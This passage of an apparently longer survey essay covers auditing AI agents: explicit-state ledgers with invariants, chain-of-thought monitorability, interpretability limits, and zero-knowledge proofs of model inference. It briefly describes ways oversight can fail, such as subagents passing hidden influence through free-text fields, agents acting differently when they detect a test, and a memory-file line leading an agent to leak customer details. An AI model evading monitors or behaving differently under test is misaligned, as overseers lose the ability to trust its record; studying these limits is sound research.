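The result closest to "no hidden state" is that a subagent proposes the same action in two global states if it receives the same slice and the same oracle replies in both. This follows from Sterling's definition of an agent as a function of its slice and the oracle's replies. A real agent might not fit this definition, for example if it kept private notes from earlier cases.

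The theorems are about a mathematical model of the architecture. Sterling has published working code, but acknowledges that real software has bugs and recommends adding a monitoring layer around each agent. The proofs assume that the surrounding software records outside facts correctly. If it records an approval that no manager gave, the refund will be wrong even though the invariants hold. The proofs don't cover the confidentiality of the ledger or later tampering by someone with access to the disk. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions. However, the main induction is short enough to check by hand.

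Human overrides weaken the first theorem's guarantee. When the meta-agent escalates a proposal, all other proposals wait until a person decides, and that person may adopt a state that violates the invariants. The guarantee then holds only if every such decision respects them. The ledger records who decided, which state they chose and whether it satisfied each invariant, so an auditor can find every override that violated one.

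### Private reasoning, public evidence

A less strict design lets agents reason in private but does not count that reasoning as evidence. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called iCORE, which keeps two linked graphs. One records agents' observable actions and outputs, such as messages, tool results and reports. The other records what work remains, its status and who is responsible for it. An "audit map" connects the graphs by attaching evidence to each change in the work's status.

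Hidden prompts and chains of thought may influence an agent in this system, but they cannot support a decision. The refund agent might privately conclude that a parcel never arrived, but for that claim to be accepted, the agent would have to link it to an observable item, such as the courier's tracking record, together with a certificate that passes a declared validation procedure. If someone later revokes the certificate, every claim that depends on it needs new support.

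This addresses the weakness in the refund example. Sterling's meta-agent checks whether the approval field contains "yes", while iCORE also requires evidence for how the "yes" got there. This check depends on the quality of the validator, as one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows. They made the validator accept wrong results 65% of the time. The system's average process-quality score hardly changed, from 0.818 to 0.812, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed the fall in the score for correct final results, from 1.000 to 0.704.

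Their other results are harder to apply to real agents. Across 882 runs on small structured tasks, many with deliberate faults, a monitor with the full record identified every unsupported claim and every poor assignment of work. This result is nearly true by definition, because Zhang and colleagues define these defects in terms of the full record. In the runs with a real language model, feedback from the audit raised the final score from 0.356 to 0.667 and lengthened runs by about 17%. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and it chose actions from a prepared list instead of solving the tasks itself.

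### Event sourcing

Both designs draw on existing ways to store a program's history. In event sourcing, an established software pattern, a program stores every change as an event and computes its current values from those events, as a bookkeeper works out a balance from a ledger. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a coding agent built this way. For this agent, saving an event takes less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to respond.

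dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, adds a gate like Sterling's. Coding agents may only state their intentions in a fixed format, and a deterministic program validates each one and writes it to the log. In the larger of two case studies, four agents completed 50 tasks on a clinical dashboard and left 86 events.

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, goes further and puts the agent's goals, rules, tool calls and results into a single log. Nakajima compares this approach to the "blackboard" systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which separate programs solved a problem by reading from and writing to a shared store. Those programs were narrow, and people had to write the logic that decided which one ran next. Nakajima argues that language models remove both limitations.

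Replaying a log requires each step to give the same result again, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently. Nakajima's software therefore saves every reply under a fingerprint of the complete request, and during a replay it looks up the saved reply instead of calling the model. The auditor can reconstruct everything that followed from the reply, but the replay doesn't test whether the model would give that reply again or show why it gave it. Replays also become slower as logs grow, because even a run with a million events has to be replayed from the beginning.

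*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes the most elaborate of these systems. The software computes the model's input from an append-only log and stores each record before the action it authorises begins. But if the software crashes between making a payment and recording the result, the log alone cannot show whether the money left the account. The log also omits the short notes, written for that type of model, at the end of each request. Reproducing a request exactly requires those notes and the version of the software that formatted it.

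### Earlier proposals for reasoning in the open

AI safety researchers had earlier proposed making the reasoning readable as well as the state around it. In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022), Tamera Lanham suggested having language models reason in text, which people and other models could inspect for signs of danger without interpreting weights or activations. This works only if the reasoning is authentic, meaning that the text actually leads to the answer.

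That condition became a research subject of its own. Lanham published a follow-up on measuring and improving the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning in July 2023 and studied the same problem at Anthropic, according to Forethought's profile page *Tamera Lanham*. Models that write out their reasoning have since become standard, and researchers now ask how far they can rely on monitoring that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives two reasons for some confidence: today's models cannot do sufficiently complicated computations without writing down intermediate steps, and they often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

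Newer architectures could remove the first reason by letting models do more of their reasoning in activations, which researchers call "neuralese". *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes work on designs that do the opposite and move more of the reasoning into text. A model's opaque serial depth, which is how much it can compute between readable steps, is therefore partly a design choice.

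The London company Conjecture proposed a more radical change in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a plan to build systems whose limits people can predict, in place of powerful end-to-end models that nobody understands. The company withheld most technical details because it believed competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One critic pointed out in *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* that outsiders would then have to take the safety claims on trust, as they do with black-box models, and that other companies might copy the architecture without its safeguards.

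The plan later became more modest. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI from components, using language models sparingly and for specific tasks, and automating real workflows. By December 2024 the company was calling its approach "Cognitive Software", according to a copy of its publications list on Longterm Wiki. Sterling takes a similar approach to billing rules, but its architecture is public and comes with theorems that outsiders can check.

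### The rules have to come from people

A design like Sterling's can be no better than its list of fields and invariants. In Sterling's method, a human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field of work. A language model then derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it, and the expert corrects the ontology when the system misbehaves. For disclosing software vulnerabilities, this process produced nine invariants, such as a limit on how many reports one maintainer receives within a set period.

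Sterling defends this division of labour with earlier research. Language models are worse than human experts at writing ontologies but can do better than novice engineers, and on one benchmark they were better than people at reasoning about an existing ontology. When researchers gave models well-structured gibberish, the models could not work out an ontology for it, which suggests that they depend on people having already documented a subject. Sterling reports using the method in seven fields and describes this as a small sample. These fields also suit the method unusually well because they have written rules and clear procedures. Listing the relevant fields is much harder for a general office assistant, which may have to book flights and edit contracts on the same day.

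An agent can still cause harm when its list of invariants is good. Suppose one person has five customer accounts with the shop and falsely reports a missing parcel on each. The agent can refund $100 to every account and empty the $500 balance without violating either invariant. Sterling accepts that the system will enforce even a badly chosen invariant. Eisenach and colleagues say much the same about L3M, whose theorems establish what an action can do but not whether the model should have taken it.

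Defenders can reply that the loss was limited, because the model could not pay out more than $500 however badly it behaved, and the shop can add a limit per delivery address once it discovers the fraud. They can also argue that checking a short list of conditions is much easier than judging whether a proposal is wise, so it makes sense to rely on the checker for the guarantee. Both replies are good for harm that can be expressed as a limit on the state, but much of what an auditor wants to know about an agent's conduct doesn't take that form.

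### What the restrictions cost

Neither Sterling nor Nakajima measures how well agents perform under these designs. Sterling's theorems also don't guarantee that an agent gets its work done, since an agent whose every proposal fails still satisfies them. Eisenach and colleagues did measure performance, running the same model, Claude Opus 5, on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts at each task.

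| Setup | Tasks solved | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

A shell lets an agent run almost any command. Without it, every L3M tool either has effects that the software can undo or stays within limits that a person set in advance. Removing the shell reduced the success rate from 41.7% to 27.0%, or about five tasks. The larger gap between Claude Code and L3M without a shell also reflects differences in tuning, since Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M.

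These figures measure the loss from limiting what an agent can do, separately from any loss from logging its state, because L3M keeps the same log with or without a shell. The OpenHands measurements suggest that logging adds very little overhead, so the main drawback of this approach is probably that the agent's tools must be narrowed until a program can check each action. Having a second model review every shell command instead left the success rate about the same but required roughly 85% more model calls.

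### The model behind the proposals

The language model that writes the proposals still has activations that nobody can read. Defenders of explicit state reasonably answer that these activations cannot carry anything over to the next step if the software gives the model a fresh slice of the state each time and stores everything it returns. The activations also cannot change the state themselves, since only the meta-agent can do that. Sterling's main theorem holds even if every subagent is malicious.

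This answer works only if the fields are easy to understand. If the state includes a free-text field, such as a note on the customer's file, one subagent can leave a message there that influences another. An auditor can read the note but may not see how it will affect the model that reads it next.

The answer also does not address how the model chooses between permitted actions. Suppose two customers send the same complaint, and the refund agent proposes $80 for one and nothing for the other because of their names. The $80 refund passes both invariants, and the ledger records it correctly. But the ledger records only decisions on proposals, so the second customer does not appear in it unless the designer also logs incoming requests. If both requests are logged, an auditor could see that the agent treated the two customers differently, but would still have to find out why.

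## The view that a complete record still leaves the mechanism unexplained

Suppose the shop logs everything about the two complaints, including every activation behind both replies. Sceptics of full observability argue that an auditor may still be unable to say why one customer got $80 and the other got nothing, because the log records the value of each activation without explaining what it does.

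Neural networks are an unusually clear example of this problem. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment and change any number inside it. This is like a physicist being able to see and move every atom. Yet they write that an understanding of these networks "remains elusive".

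### Functional, structural and run transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides knowledge of a computer system into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

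Someone can know which model a program is meant to compute, how its code works, or what happens in the hardware running it, without knowing the other two. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew which model two standard software packages were meant to compute, but they found errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. When a balloon carries a telescope to high altitude, cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's memory and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover that by studying the code.

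A full log provides at most run transparency, and perhaps not all of it, because Creel's definition includes knowledge of the data that shaped the program. Google researchers used an image classifier to generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures included arms lifting the weights, probably because the training photographs often showed arms too. A log of the classifier's later runs would contain every activation but no information about those photographs.

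Creel accepts that an observer with the weights and an input picture could trace every neuron's response, at least in a smaller network. The trace would not explain why the network classified the picture correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Engineers know the learning algorithm, which adjusted the weights during training, but not the algorithm that the network learned. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person has to reverse-engineer. In the refund agent, anyone can read the rules in Sterling's checking program, but nobody wrote the rules by which the language model chooses an amount.

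### Why reading every step may not help

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowing how its result came about. The process is essentially opaque if nobody with that person's abilities could know them all. An agent's activations easily meet this description. With one vector per layer for each token, the email agent's run of 40,000 tokens produces about 17.5 billion numbers, and reading one per second would take around 550 years.

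A process can be opaque because it runs too fast for people to follow or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs, according to *Extending Ourselves*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Humphreys. A log solves the problem of speed, since an auditor can read it at leisure, but it does not provide a missing algorithm. Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

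Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that even someone who had read and checked the complete record could lack understanding. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable v was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not know that the earlier value, together with two other variables, is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

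Beisbart's example shows why Humphreys's definition is too narrow for an audit. The auditor of the two complaints needs to know what the agent would have offered if the customers had swapped names. That run never took place, so recording more values from the actual runs would not provide the answer.

### A logged score that causes nothing

A log can mislead. In an invented example, a refund agent has handled 1,000 requests, and the model has filled in a field called "risk score" for each one. The 200 requests from accounts less than a month old all have a score of 0.8, and the agent refused them. The other 800 have a score of 0.2, and the agent paid them. An auditor would naturally conclude that high risk scores cause refusals, especially given the field's name.

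But two different rules inside the model would produce exactly this log:

Rule A: refuse if the risk score is above 0.5
Rule B: refuse if the account is new

Under rule B, the account's age determines both the score and the refusal, and the score has no effect. The log already contains the account's age, so the problem is not a missing field. Logging another million requests wouldn't help either if new accounts always had high scores.

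An intervention can distinguish between the two rules. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, uses a definition associated with the philosopher James Woodward, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable stays fixed. To apply this definition, the auditor reruns a refused request, overriding the score but leaving the account's age unchanged.

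| Account | Risk score | Under rule A | Under rule B | Times in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.8 | Refuse | Refuse | 200 |
| Old | 0.2 | Pay | Pay | 800 |
| New | 0.2, set by the auditor | Pay | Refuse | 0 |
| Old | 0.8, set by the auditor | Refuse | Pay | 0 |

If the agent still refuses the new account at a score of 0.2, rule A is wrong. Because the model's output is partly random, the auditor should repeat each test many times and compare the refusal rates. Changing the account's opening date in the request would not distinguish the two rules, since the score would change too. The difference also matters to the shop, because capping the score at 0.4 would reduce refusals under rule A but not under rule B.

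Logs can sometimes settle such a question without an experiment. If a bug had given thirty new accounts a score of 0.2, the outcomes of those thirty requests would have distinguished between the rules. And if the rule were in the harness, the auditor could read it. Interventions can mislead because the model may never have processed a new account with a low score, so its response could be an effect of the unfamiliar combination. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence that a change in behaviour fits the proposed explanation and is not just the effect of disturbing the network.

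Labels that researchers attach to activations also call for caution, because the model may not use the information they describe. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Similarly, a researcher might be able to read a customer's risk level from the model's activations even though the model never uses it to decide on refunds.

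Nautilus describes a rule-based system that was trained on the records of pneumonia patients and learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The correlation was misleading because the asthma patients had done well as a result of extra care, which a hospital that trusted the rule might have withheld. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the system's rules. They were sure that neural networks trained on the same records had learned the same correlation, but it would have been harder to find there.

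### A chip with every transistor on record

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a complete record explains about a system that people already understand. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs of the silicon. A simulation built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 GB of data per second. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

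Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard analyses of neuroscience would produce anything like this description.

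One of these analyses is the lesion study, in which researchers see which abilities disappear when part of a brain is damaged. For the chip, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| Only one game fails | 186 |
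| No effect | About 1,565 |

No part of the chip is specialised for any game, though some of the 186 transistors appear to be "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors", much as a brain area might appear to be responsible for recognising faces. Jonas and Kording call the finding of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and the games differ in which of these they need. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that had to carry a digit while starting up, disabling a transistor that handles carrying would stop Donkey Kong and not the other two, but it would also stop any game outside the three that carries a digit.

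The lesions were interventions, and they correctly showed that Donkey Kong does not start without that transistor. It would be a mistake to infer that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. An intervention can rule out a false cause, as in the risk score example, but it doesn't by itself show what a component does.

The analyses that only observed the chip had similar problems. Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording display five of the transistors that switched on at rates closely following the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five was directly involved in setting it. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, yet a model that assumed independence was bad at predicting how 64 of them behaved together. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed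 rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

Some results were partly right. Jonas and Kording looked for influences between parts of the chip using Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, another small store, but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the opposite direction. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Finding these signals would still not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

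Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive and warn against generalising from processors to brains. They simulated only ten seconds of each game, and they think lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They blame the methods for the failure and do not conclude that a neuroscientist could never understand the chip.

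### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, for neural networks, complete data and respectable analyses can yield plausible findings that leave the mechanism unknown or misdescribe it. It does not show that the mechanism cannot be understood, since engineers understand the chip very well.

People understand the chip because people designed it, but nobody designed the algorithm that a language model learns, and a network could be harder to understand for that reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that humans can understand such algorithms the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and argue that without it the attempt to explain networks mechanistically is hopeless.

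The tools for studying neural networks are much better than those for studying brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists some advantages, including that researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, read all the weights, switch neurons off or set them to chosen values, and study exactly the same network as their colleagues. The essay mentions one team that made a game-playing agent blind to a particular enemy without affecting its other skills, and another that rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it back in. Jonas and Kording discuss a demanding standard for understanding a part of a system, which is being able to replace it with a synthetic one. The second team's result comes close to meeting that standard.

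Jonas and Kording could also manipulate their simulated chip however they liked, so free access does not explain the whole difference. Their lesion experiment was blunt because it disabled single transistors while the chip ran games that used many functions at once. An engineer studying the refund agent can isolate one computation by writing thousands of pairs of complaints that differ only in the customer's name, then copying activations from one run into the other. How well such experiments work on large models has to be tested, but they are far more informative than disabling parts at random.

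Crude experiments can also make a component look less important than it is. Millière and Buckner cite findings that researchers can deactivate many of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with little visible effect. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, where experimenters can observe and change everything. Auditors could similarly build a refund agent with a known bias and check whether their methods detect it.

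### Why disclosure may not lead to accountability

Even if an auditor finds out why the agent refused a refund, someone still has to act on the finding. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to agent logs.

An organisation can hide an awkward fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. A shop could make a full disclosure by handing over terabytes of activations and still explain nothing. Disclosure also achieves little against organisations that can ignore public criticism, as the data broker industry has largely done. Even full access does not guarantee a diagnosis. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem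 arose.

Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. For the shop, this would mean asking who set the refund budget, who reads the complaints and whether a refused customer can appeal to a person. *Transparent to whom* makes the related argument that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience for what they disclose.

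These conceptual arguments are supported by examples but do not measure how often disclosure fails. They also do not make records unnecessary. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, and a customer will find it hard to contest a refusal that nobody logged.

### What auditors can do without the mechanism

The usual reply to the sceptics is that auditors routinely reach sound verdicts about firms, aircraft and people without knowing the underlying mechanism. An accountant can establish that a clerk paid a false invoice without knowing how the clerk's brain works. In testimony published by openparliament.ca (2019), Aaron Snow told a Canadian parliamentary committee that we don't generally judge each other by how our inner "code" works. He suggested that as software becomes harder to comprehend, it may become more important to hold systems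 responsible for their outcomes. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives a philosophical defence of a similar idea for computer simulations, arguing that people can gain knowledge from a process with some opaque steps if there are good grounds for considering it reliable.

This reply is strongest for questions of compliance, such as whether a manager approved a $150 refund. It is weaker for rules about reasons, such as that the agent must not consider a customer's name. Still, an auditor can learn a lot by rerunning many requests with the names changed and comparing the offers. The auditor needs a working copy of the agent as well as its log to do this, but doesn't need to know its activations.

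The comparison with aircraft is less helpful for questions about causes than it seems. Flight recorder data is useful because engineers already know how an aircraft's control surfaces affect its movement. When investigating people's actions, investigators can draw on long experience of human motives and ask people for their reasons. A language model can also state its reasons, but the text may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

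The reply holds for many causes outside the model. If an investigator suspects that a line in MEMORY.md led the email agent to disclose a customer's details, they can delete the line, rerun the agent several times and see whether the disclosures stop. This can show that the line made a difference without explaining why the model followed it. A developer may need that explanation to prevent a differently worded line from causing the same failure.

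Past conduct predicts future conduct as long as conditions stay much the same. If an agent has made 3,000 independent decisions without a violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true violation rate for decisions of that kind is below about 0.1%. That record is weak evidence about a new version of the model with different weights, or about an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test.

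Even if the model stays the same, the record may not show how the agent will act when its work changes. Suppose the shop takes over a competitor and imports its customers as new accounts, each with a risk score of 0.2 already filled in. Under rule A the agent will pay all their refund requests, and under rule B it will refuse them all. The thousand logged decisions fit both rules, so the shop can't tell from them which will happen.

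## The view that compliance should be proved with as little disclosure as possible

To find out why the refund agent paid one customer and not another, an auditor may need to read both complaints, look up both accounts and rerun the agent many times. This exposes the customers' private details and could reveal limits useful to a fraudster. Some designers therefore think full logging is the wrong goal. They argue that it endangers users, trade secrets and sometimes public safety, while most outsiders only need assurance that the agent followed the rules.

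In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues made this case for automated decisions in general, such as choosing whom to audit for tax or search at an airport. They argue that transparency is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. Publishing a rule doesn't show that anyone applied it, so a traveller who has read the airport's selection rule may still wonder whether an official picked them out on a whim. Transparency is unnecessary because cryptography can show that an organisation followed a rule while the rule stays secret. Secrecy can also be legitimate. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, tax cheats would learn to avoid them.

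Kroll and colleagues want organisations to prove "procedural regularity". An organisation would have to show that it applied the same rule to everyone, fixed that rule before knowing whom it would affect, can reproduce each decision, and let no interested party control the random choices.

### Commit, act, prove

Their method depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short number computed from a file, and it works like a sealed envelope: outsiders cannot read the file from the number, and the owner cannot swap the file later without detection. The shop could use commitments as follows:

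1. Before the agent handles any requests, the shop publishes a commitment A to its refund rule.
2. For each request, it publishes a commitment B to the inputs and a commitment C to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the decision in C. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If a customer sues, a court can order the shop to open the commitments and can check the contents against the published numbers.

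Anyone can see whether all the decisions refer to the same A. Without the third step, the shop could seal a meaningless file, and nobody would notice until a court asked for it.

Decisions that involve chance need extra care, as Kroll and colleagues show with the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of favouritism, but publishing the list of entrants would violate their privacy. Even full disclosure would not show whether an official had rerun the draw until favoured applicants won, because the software used random numbers that nobody could reproduce. Kroll and colleagues propose computing every random choice from one starting number, the seed, built partly from values outside the government's control. The same remedy applies to language models, since a company could rerun a model until it gave a convenient answer.

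### A worked example

Suppose the shop keeps its approval limit secret because customers might otherwise claim amounts just below it. The limit is $100, which the shop writes as 10, in tens of dollars. It picks a random key, 4, and computes

2¹⁰ × 3⁴ mod 23 = 12 × 12 mod 23 = 6,

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. The shop publishes the 6. To open the commitment later, it reveals the 10 and the 4, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

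Nobody can work out the limit from the 6 alone, because every limit from $0 to $100 produces 6 with some key. A limit of $50 does so with the key 6, since 2⁵ × 3⁶ mod 23 is also 6. With numbers this small, the shop could find that key and falsely claim afterwards that its limit had been $50. Real versions of this scheme, called a Pedersen commitment, use numbers hundreds of digits long. There is no known practical way to find a second limit and key that give the same result with such numbers, as long as nobody knows which power of the first base equals the second.

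Opening the commitment reveals the limit, and a zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Suppose the shop commits to its limit again a month later, with the key 9, and publishes 2¹⁰ × 3⁹ mod 23 = 9. An auditor wants to know whether the limit has changed. The shop reveals only the difference between its two keys, which is 5, and the auditor checks that 6 × 3⁵ mod 23 = 9. With full-sized numbers, this would convince the auditor that the limit was the same both times without revealing what it was. (A strict zero-knowledge proof would hide the 5 as well.)

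Modern zero-knowledge proofs can do this for any program. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a lender could prove that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed their credit score. The shop could in principle prove that swapping the two customers' names would not have changed their refunds, but to do so it would have to prove what a language model computed.

### The cost of proving a model's output

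*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The provider rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Matrix multiplication consists of very long sums, which the auditor can check with a method called sumcheck. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds to check, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round, the auditor sends a random challenge that a cheating provider would almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the provider proves that each result appears in a table fixed in advance. The provider has to process every activation to make the proof, but the auditor receives none of them.

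Proving compliance with so little disclosure was impractical until very recently. *DiFR* (November 2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, cited one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which can prove inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, and an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin,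 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for open-weight models that proves 4,096 tokens in a minute and a half.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 2.6 | One A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
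| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches of 24 | 110 | One H100 |

The comparison is rough because the hardware and security levels differ. Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is affordable for a disputed refund but not for every reply from a busy service.

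The two newer systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the model's most likely next word or word piece. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Sable covers every token, where the reply stops, and sampling from an agreed seed. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

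Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't reproducible enough to prove. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A proof about the altered model is no evidence of what the original would have written, so a provider has to serve the altered model to customers.

Neither system has proved a run as long as the email agent's 40,000 tokens. FlashProve's tests used 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable's longest was 16,384. Proving only the step that wrote the email would not avoid the length problem, because that step depends on everything in the context.

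Methods with weaker guarantees are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample of them. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference for the 7-billion-parameter model used in the comparison. But the sampled proof discloses some weights and activations, which the stricter systems are meant to avoid. Trusted hardware, which produces evidence of what software it is running, is also fast, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

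For now, the most practical use may be to prove which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from FAR.AI, points out that this would tell an auditor whether earlier evaluations still apply or whether the company has since modified the model. Such a proof is useful even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

### Full logs and data minimization

In Europe, full logging conflicts with data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose (data minimization). Organisations must not keep data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires, and people can often demand that their data be erased. A full log of the email agent would include every customer file the agent opened, even if the email never mentioned that customer. It would also contain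 a second copy of whatever the email disclosed.

The GDPR does not forbid logs. It requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and the right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The conflict is therefore about how much logging is necessary. Checking the rule on approvals requires a few fields, while judging whether the email identified a customer requires the email's text.

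Operators have to decide which records to keep before they know what an investigation will need, and an operator who keeps everything in case it becomes useful will find it hard to argue that all of it is necessary. Commitments help only in part. The shop could delete a customer's file and its key after six months and keep the commitment, which on its own reveals nothing about the customer, but an auditor who arrives in the seventh month could not open the commitment.

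Logs also record what employees do, including who approved what and how quickly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that keeping records for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and meet resistance at work.

### Why developers withhold raw reasoning

Developers of hosted models often show customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, consider two of the reasons legitimate. First, rivals could train their own models on the raw text (distillation), which AI companies accused competitors of doing in 2026. Second, the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, so a log of the raw text could reveal details the model had refused to provide.

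Withholding the raw text for these reasons also protects the developer from criticism, and an outsider who sees only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving qualified third parties access to the raw text under clear terms. They have in mind evaluators who work inside the company, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers.

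There are precedents for this. In a pilot assessment, several developers gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Google DeepMind has said that it may share raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could easily leak. In each case the developer still decides who gets access and what they see, which is a serious weakness if the developer is also under investigation.

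### Showing people different parts of the record

Access can also depend on a person's role. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a full record may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a short summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. They propose separate views of a single record, linked by a shared identifier for each action. For the leaked email, the views might be:

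| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Developer | The full run, including errors and retries |
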